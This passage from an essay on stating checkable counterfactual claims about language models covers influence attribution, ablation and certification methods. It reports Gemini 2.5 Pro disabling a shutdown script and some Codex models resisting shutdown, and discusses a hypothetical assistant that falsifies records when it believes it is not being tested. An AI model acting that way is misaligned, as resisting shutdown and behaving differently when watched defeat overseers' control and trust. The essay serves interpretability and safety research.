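- It is non-influential if the model did not give the suggested answer, or gives it at least three times without the suggestion.
- They leave it unscored if the model adopted the suggested answer and also gives it in exactly two of the four tries.

Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions that it credits and the share of non-influential ones that it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. Nine of them credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

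Their training method, CREDIT, uses the labels to correct the model's own responses. The model answers questions that come with a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer. The researchers replace only the last line of each response, naming the information if it was influential and writing "none" if it wasn't. They then fine-tune the model on the corrected responses. The table shows balanced accuracy on user suggestions, for all answers and for those that agreed with the suggestion.

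| Model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Agreeing answers, before | Agreeing answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | – | 0.77 |

Answers that agree with the user's suggestion are the harder test. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores 0.76 to 0.89 overall for the three models built on Qwen, but does no better than chance on the agreeing answers. It also gives users no information beyond the match itself, which they can already see.

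None of the alternatives to CREDIT worked on Qwen3-8B. Telling the model to name only information that changed its answer gave an accuracy of 0.51, and training it on shuffled labels gave 0.50. Training it to acknowledge influence in its reasoning gave 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer. CREDIT also helped with some kinds of information absent from its training. Accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for tags in the question's metadata, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 for notes in the system prompt.

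In these labels, the model's own knowledge acts as the second cue. If that knowledge and the user's suggestion would each be enough to produce the answer, the suggestion counts as non-influential. That is the right label for a user who wants to know whether the model's agreement is independent evidence, but it is less suitable for describing how a particular answer came about. In one case, the model did not recognise a phrase in the question and followed a search result, but at least three of its four answers without that result were the same. The search result was labelled "non-influential", although it seems to have caused the answer in that run, like Suzy's rock.

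The original problem returns when two documents support the same answer. If the model doesn't know the answer and either document would supply it, removing one at a time leaves the answer unchanged, so both are labelled non-influential. Training on such labels would teach the model to say "none" when it had relied on the documents. Zhou and colleagues point out that testing for joint influence requires removing combinations. With five documents and four answers generated per removal, testing every combination takes 124 extra answers, compared with 20 for removing one document at a time. In their own experiments with several pieces of information, the pieces supported conflicting answers.

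### Deleting, negating and replacing information

A counterfactual about a piece of information also needs an alternative value, and "absent" is only one option. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a case from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer in which a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march. The soldiers obey any officer, but follow the major if the orders conflict.

| Change | To the sergeant's order | To the major's order |
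|---|---|---|
| Delete it | They march | They march |
| Replace it with "halt" | They march | They halt |

Deleting either order suggests that neither mattered, but replacing each with a different order suggests that the major's did. A variable for an order therefore needs at least three values: no order, "march" and some other order.

The data from Zhou and colleagues show a similar difference. Untrained Qwen3-8B reliably answered 341 of 500 questions correctly without any suggestion. Of these, it got 7 wrong when given a correct suggestion and 64 wrong when given a wrong one. For the 334 it got right with a correct suggestion, the answer stays correct when the suggestion is deleted, so the suggestion is labelled "non-influential". But replacing it with a wrong suggestion led to a wrong answer on at least 57 of the 334 (17%), and a test based on replacement would label those suggestions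 influential. Some of these changes could be chance, because the comparison uses one sampled answer per version of the question.

A third option is to negate the statement, changing "I think the answer is Canberra" to "I don't think the answer is Canberra" instead of deleting it. This gives the model a reason to avoid an answer it might otherwise have reached by itself, but no rival answer to adopt. A suggestible model would probably change its answer more often after negation than after deletion, but less often than after a replacement that names a rival, though this could depend on the wording.

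Deletion better tests whether the model would have given the answer unaided, while replacement better tests whether it would have followed the user to a different answer. Deletion isn't always possible, however, because removing a system prompt, or a tool's output in the middle of a long task, may change the task itself.

### Three ways to remove a component

Researchers test components of a network in much the same way, by disabling them and seeing how the output changes, which is called ablation. A neuron always has some activation, so "removing" it means giving it another value. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation uses its average over a sample of texts, and resample ablation uses its value on another input, as an interchange intervention does.

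Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They give a model pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on the actual statement and $a'$ on its partner, then replacing it with $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

A dose $\lambda$ of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, −1 replaces it with the partner's activation, and 0 sets it midway between the two, where it carries no information about truth. Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, and the model's leaning towards "true" is $2 + 3\lambda$. The model answers "true" when this value is positive.

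| Method | Inserted value | Dose | Leaning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 | 5 | True |
| Mean, over equal numbers of true and false statements | 4 | 0 | 2 | True |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | −4 | False |
| Resample, from a true statement | 6 | +1 | 5 | True |
| Resample, from a false statement | 2 | −1 | −1 | False |

The claim "Without this neuron, the model would have answered 'false'" is therefore true under zero ablation, false under mean ablation, and true or false under resample ablation depending on which sample is drawn. In this example, zero ablation reverses the neuron's signal rather than removing it, and does so twice as strongly as the false partner would.

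Mean ablation is neutral on average if the sample is balanced, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction on some individual pairs. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) mentions a different problem with averages. If the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their mean is at the centre, a state the network never produces.

### Parts that seem to compensate

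A component can also look unimportant because others make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* reported this in 2023 for a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers disabled one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts by replacing its activations with those from other prompts. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's preferred word. Other late layers, which normally lowered that word's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score, so disabling a layer that contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

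Mueller classifies this as preemption, with the later layer, the backup, in Billy's role. Ablation can still detect the original layer because the compensation is incomplete, but it won't reveal the backup until someone disables the original. If the backup were perfect, removing either layer alone would change nothing, as with the two cues.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that disabling a component switches anything else on. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models, each with one or two "core" neurons that accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded to the core's signal roughly in proportion to its strength, and 52 of these opposed it. On this account, these 52 components already oppose the core in the intact network, and disabling the core only ends their opposition.

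A single ablation may not distinguish the two accounts. Suppose a core contributes 10 points, but removing it lowers the score by only 6. A backup may add 4 points once the core is gone, or a counterweight may have been subtracting 4 while the core was intact. Halving the core's strength can distinguish these cases, because a counterweight would subtract 2, while a backup that responds only to a complete loss would still add nothing. When Ahmad and colleagues tried intermediate doses, the responses were close to linear.

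Whether a component is a backup or a counterweight matters for claims about what caused an answer. A backup had no part in the original answer, whereas a counterweight weakened the model's preference for it. The new evidence covers only one task in the four main models, plus seven attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that genuine backups may exist elsewhere.

To find redundant components, researchers can disable several at once, but 30 components already form more than a billion combinations. Mueller also recommends the opposite test, activating a component where it is normally inactive. With the two cues, this means adding one cue to a prompt that has neither. The assistant then refuses, which shows that this cue is enough by itself. It is unclear how often language models have components that are redundant in this way. When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated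 such redundancy in a large model, and similar effects from different components usually add up, so removing one component still has a measurable effect.

Tracing influence step by step through a network can mislead in the other direction. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but without the boulder the hiker would have lived anyway. Similarly, one neuron can strongly affect a second neuron that strongly affects the answer, even though removing the first would leave the answer unchanged.

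## How to state a counterfactual claim so that it can be checked

Many disputes about what a model would have done come from choices that nobody wrote down. In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues proposed that researchers who study the insides of language models should specify three things whenever they make a causal claim:

- the estimand, which is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly,
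- the intervention class, which is the set of changes that the claim covers, such as replacing one layer's activations, and
- the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart.

Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, so nobody can tell them apart without a magnet. Similarly, an experiment on a network can only separate explanations that predict different results for the interventions it uses. Explanations that predict the same results for those interventions belong to the same equivalence class.

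Their example of refusal shows how the wording should follow the evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals from one layer's activations | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer changes refusals under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new attacks |
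| On one harmful request that the model obeyed, a particular edit produces a refusal | That edit would have caused a refusal in this run | The same edit works on other requests |

### Do published claims go beyond their evidence?

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They compared the rung of Pearl's ladder that each claim's method can reach with the rung that its wording suggests. For example, probing is on the first rung and replacing activations is on the second, while "encodes" and "the circuit" suggest the third. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had wording that could suggest more than the evidence supports. The gap was one rung for 41% of claims and two rungs for 12%.

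Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, did the main annotation with human oversight. People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. The check led to corrections in 16% of those claims. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified all the claims using the same written rules.

The seven models' agreement was 0.66 on the method's rung and 0.56 on the wording's rung, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Joshi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.6 beforehand. Agreement on how confident to be in each classification was only 0.11. In the main annotation, Opus 4.5 was less confident about claims with larger gaps. Because the models agreed so little on confidence, that pattern may only reflect how one model uses the confidence scale.

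The 53.5% figure is also sensitive to how the claims are annotated. It falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as strong claims, and Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9% of claims when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt. The annotation rules put "encodes" on the third rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers puts it on the first. They say the study measures how readers could interpret a claim, not what its authors meant or whether the finding is correct.

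The disagreement between annotators supports the proposal better than the percentage does. All seven annotator models agreed on which rung the wording belonged to for only 34% of claims, so the verb in a claim is a poor guide to what the experiment tested.

Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu make a similar proposal in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026). They also want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions. Two human coders found no such section in 30 more papers, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found one in the body of a paper.

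### Rewriting the warehouse claim

The researcher's original claim was that the assistant would have falsified the records if it had believed it was in real use. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether suspicion explains the refusal in this scenario. That is a reason to leave the manager's messages unchanged. Suppose also that the assistant's confidence was 0.6 for a test, 0.2 for fiction and 0.2 for real use. The researcher can then fill in the five choices one at a time:

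1. **Variables:** "It would have falsified the records if it had been less confident that it was in a test, and no more confident that it was in a story." The laboratory now needs a separate measure of each confidence. To check that the two measures can come apart, it could present a scenario openly as a game, which should raise the reading for fiction but not the reading for a test.
2. **Alternative value:** "… if its confidence in a test had been 0.1, with its confidence in fiction still at 0.2." This calls for a scale. The laboratory could ask many copies of the assistant what situation they are in, and define 0.1 as one copy in ten answering "a test".
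3. **How to set it:** "… if someone had edited its activations to produce those values." The laboratory makes the edit, checks both readings, and compares the result with equally large edits that leave both readings alone.
4. **What stays fixed:** "… with the manager's messages unchanged, the edit kept in place, and the reasoning written again with new random draws." The laboratory runs several hundred copies from the end of the manager's last message, with and without the edit. Keeping the original reasoning would test a different claim.
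5. **Mapping to the network:** "… using linear map M at layer 30." The laboratory tests M by swapping activations between conversations that it did not use to train the map. It then repeats the experiment with other maps that pass the same test.

Because the random draws are new, the outcome has to be a rate. The finished claim might be:

> If the laboratory uses map M at layer 30 to hold the assistant's confidence that the situation is a test at 0.1 and that it is fiction at 0.2, and lets the assistant write its reasoning again after the manager's last message, the assistant changes at least one failed reading to a pass in about 50% of runs, compared with about 20% without the edit.

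The numbers are invented, but anyone with the weights and the map could check a claim like this, and a rate that stayed near 20% would refute it. To follow the checklist from Joshi and colleagues, the researcher would also list which explanations they have not ruled out, which conditions they varied, and which cases the result applies to. In this example, the result applies to one version of the assistant and one scenario.

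At step 3, a researcher who wanted to predict the assistant's behaviour after release would instead rewrite the scenario to make it more realistic, and use the map only to check that the assistant's confidence had changed.

### The single case

The finished claim is about a rate, but the researcher originally claimed that the assistant would have falsified the records in this particular conversation. More runs can't settle the original claim, because its truth also depends on how the random draws in the actual and imagined cases are linked.

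One response is to allow more than one answer. Standard structural causal models assume that the actual world and an intervention together determine a single counterfactual world. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, calls this unrealistic and allows an equation to have several possible results for the same inputs. If an equation's inputs stay the same, its actual result carries over to the counterfactual world. Morgenbesser's coin would therefore still land heads, since the bet is not an input to the toss. The assistant's belief is an input to its answer, so if the belief changes, the assistant might falsify the records or might refuse. The researcher can then say what the assistant might have done, but not what it would have done.

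Single-case claims are easier to check when they involve no sampling, but Joshi and colleagues are cautious about these too. They consider a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if one layer had held its activations for the Colosseum. They argue that swapping the activations is not enough to answer this, because it does not provide a structural model of the background factors behind that run.

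This seems too strict for one pass through a network with known weights, where there are no hidden factors to infer. The caution is more justified for a claim about where the model believed the tower was, because the swap may change other things too.

### Asserting only what holds on every filling

Specifying every choice makes a claim checkable but narrow. A writer can instead leave some choices open and assert only what is true however they are filled in, an approach philosophers call supervaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* describes how Stalnaker applied it to the supposition that Bizet and Verdi were compatriots. Some ways of making "closest world" precise make Bizet Italian, and others make Verdi French.

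*From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) describes the general method of keeping what is already settled, considering every admissible way of completing the rest, and counting as true whatever holds in all the completions. For causal claims, each completion needs a causal model, because a causal formula is true or false only in a given model with given background factors (*Causes and Explanations*). When we apply this method to the admissible fillings of a counterfactual claim, the claim is true or false if it is well-defined, and indeterminate otherwise.

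In the example with three confidences, the assistant's probability of misconduct was 0.2. Lowering to 0.1 its confidence that it was being tested gave three answers, depending on what stayed fixed: its confidence that the situation was fictional, fiction's share of the remaining confidence, or its total confidence that the situation was unreal.

| Claim about misconduct after the change | Fiction fixed (0.2) | Share fixed (0.45) | Unreal fixed (0.7) | Verdict |
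|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would have been above 0.5 | False | False | True | Indeterminate |
| It would have been at least 0.2 | True | True | True | True |
| It would have been above 0.8 | False | False | False | False |

The researcher can therefore say that this change would not have made the assistant safer, without deciding which variables are right.

Supervaluation has the odd consequence that "Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi would have been French" can be definitely true even though neither half is. Lewis rejected this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives an argument in its favour. Most people think it 50% likely that an unflipped fair coin would have landed heads if flipped, and 50% likely that it would have landed tails. Since both can't be true, the probability that one or the other is true must be 100%.

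The verdict also depends on which fillings count as admissible. Adding a filling can make a true or false claim indeterminate, but it can't make a true claim false. A researcher could therefore get a definite verdict by leaving out the fillings that would make the claim indeterminate. This is a good reason to publish the list of fillings before running the experiments.

### Certified agreement

Testing every intervention may be too expensive. In September 2026, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, introduced a method that avoids this when several causal models fit the same observations:

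1. Keep every candidate model that fits the observations.
2. Find an admissible intervention on which two candidates disagree, normally the cheapest one.
3. Run it on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates the remaining candidates.

If the true model was among the candidates, every remaining candidate agrees with the real system on all admissible interventions within the limit, including those nobody ran, so it doesn't matter which one is the true model.

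Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on networks that look at images of three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two the network must classify as at least 5 or below 5. In the observed images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answer 26% of the time.

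They then audited 18 networks whose internal parts matched a simple causal model more closely, using 10 images for each. Certification took an average of 13.6 recolourings or digit swaps per image. Whenever the true model was among the candidates, every certificate was correct to within 0.05 in the network's output probability.

The certificates can fail without warning if the true model is not among the candidates. In three of the networks, the unit that every candidate treated as the pointer had no effect on the output. When the admissible interventions included setting this unit, 97% of runs at the highest cost limit ended in a false certificate. The method missed the error because it only tests interventions on which the candidates disagree, and they were all wrong about this unit in the same way. Testing twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates.

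The same could happen with the warehouse assistant. If suspicion affects refusal through the same variable in every candidate model, that agreement is no evidence that it does so in the assistant. The laboratory would also have to test interventions on which the candidates agree. This would be harder than with the digit networks, which each had one unit per digit, because the laboratory would first have to learn an alignment map for the language model.

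Like supervaluation, certified agreement looks for answers shared by all the remaining possibilities. But Khanzadeh and colleagues' candidates are rival hypotheses about one system, and experiments can rule some of them out. The models with "test and fiction" and with "test and unreal" are both correct about the assistant, so no experiment can eliminate either. Certification can supply an unknown answer once the researcher has specified the intervention, but it can't determine what the researcher meant by "believed".

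### Is there one correct filling?

Many claims about networks would not need supervaluation if Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are right. They argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This rules out explanations that only reproduce the output.

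But someone still has to decide which activations correspond to which step. In the network that copies three numbers and then adds them, x + y and y + z both match the activations perfectly, each under a different map. Even if only one account of the computation were correct, we would still have to decide which part of it counts as the assistant's belief.

### The pragmatist objection

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues propose judging methods by their results. They explain why they gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now recommend proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Their main example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which exposed misconduct that the ordinary tests had missed, although the researchers understood little of the model's internals.

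Another example needed no access to activations. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

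The objection succeeds here because a complete causal model would have added little. "Gemini would have complied if the prompt had given shutdown priority" is a clear claim, and the team tested it directly. The explanation that Gemini was confused is less certain, since a model that had a goal of staying on but obeyed explicit orders might also have complied. The team mentions later work by Palisade, a research group, in which some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

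Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues partly accept this, warning that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception. They also acknowledge that the vector used on Sonnet 4.5 might contain concepts related to misconduct, though they doubt it does, and they ask whether it really represents awareness of fiction. Both points about the vector concern which variable it changes.

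The pragmatists are right that a laboratory can find or fix a problem without a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues allow for this too, since they require less precise identification for classifying outputs than for editing individual facts. But success on a proxy task doesn't justify saying that Sonnet 4.5 would have misbehaved 8% of the time if it had believed the scenarios were real, because that claim requires the choices that the pragmatic approach leaves open.

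### Ordinary claims are loose too

People make counterfactual claims about each other without listing interventions. "If you ate that mushroom, you would die" is useful without specifying whether you would fry it or eat it raw, because it would kill you either way. Speakers also usually share enough context to exclude strange possibilities. When they don't, as with Bizet and Verdi, ordinary claims become unclear too.

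Given this objection, researchers shouldn't have to spell out all five choices every time. The short sentence is good enough if every reasonable way of reducing the assistant's suspicion leads it to falsify the records, but not if researchers already know that the methods give different results. For example, training Qwen3-8B to believe that it was incapable had a much larger effect on its "I don't know" answers than stating the belief in its prompt.

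### No list is complete

Someone can always invent another steering vector or a more convincing scenario, so a researcher can't show that a counterfactual claim holds under every possible intervention. This is a valid objection to calling the claim true without qualification. But the researcher can say that the claim holds for a published list of interventions, and anyone can challenge it by finding an admissible method that gives a different answer.

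A rule can cover more than a list. For example, the laboratory could admit any rewritten scenario that keeps the manager's request and that independent readers judge realistic. It could then test a random sample. If a share ρ of the admissible scenarios would contradict the claim, the number of tests needed to find at least one of them with probability 1 − β is about

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\rho}.$$

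Khanzadeh and colleagues give the same formula for checking their certificates. Twenty tests have about a 95% chance of finding a contradiction if 15% of scenarios contradict the claim, but about 300 are needed for the same chance if only 1% do. The sample gives no information about scenarios that the rule excludes or that the laboratory's way of writing scenarios would never produce.
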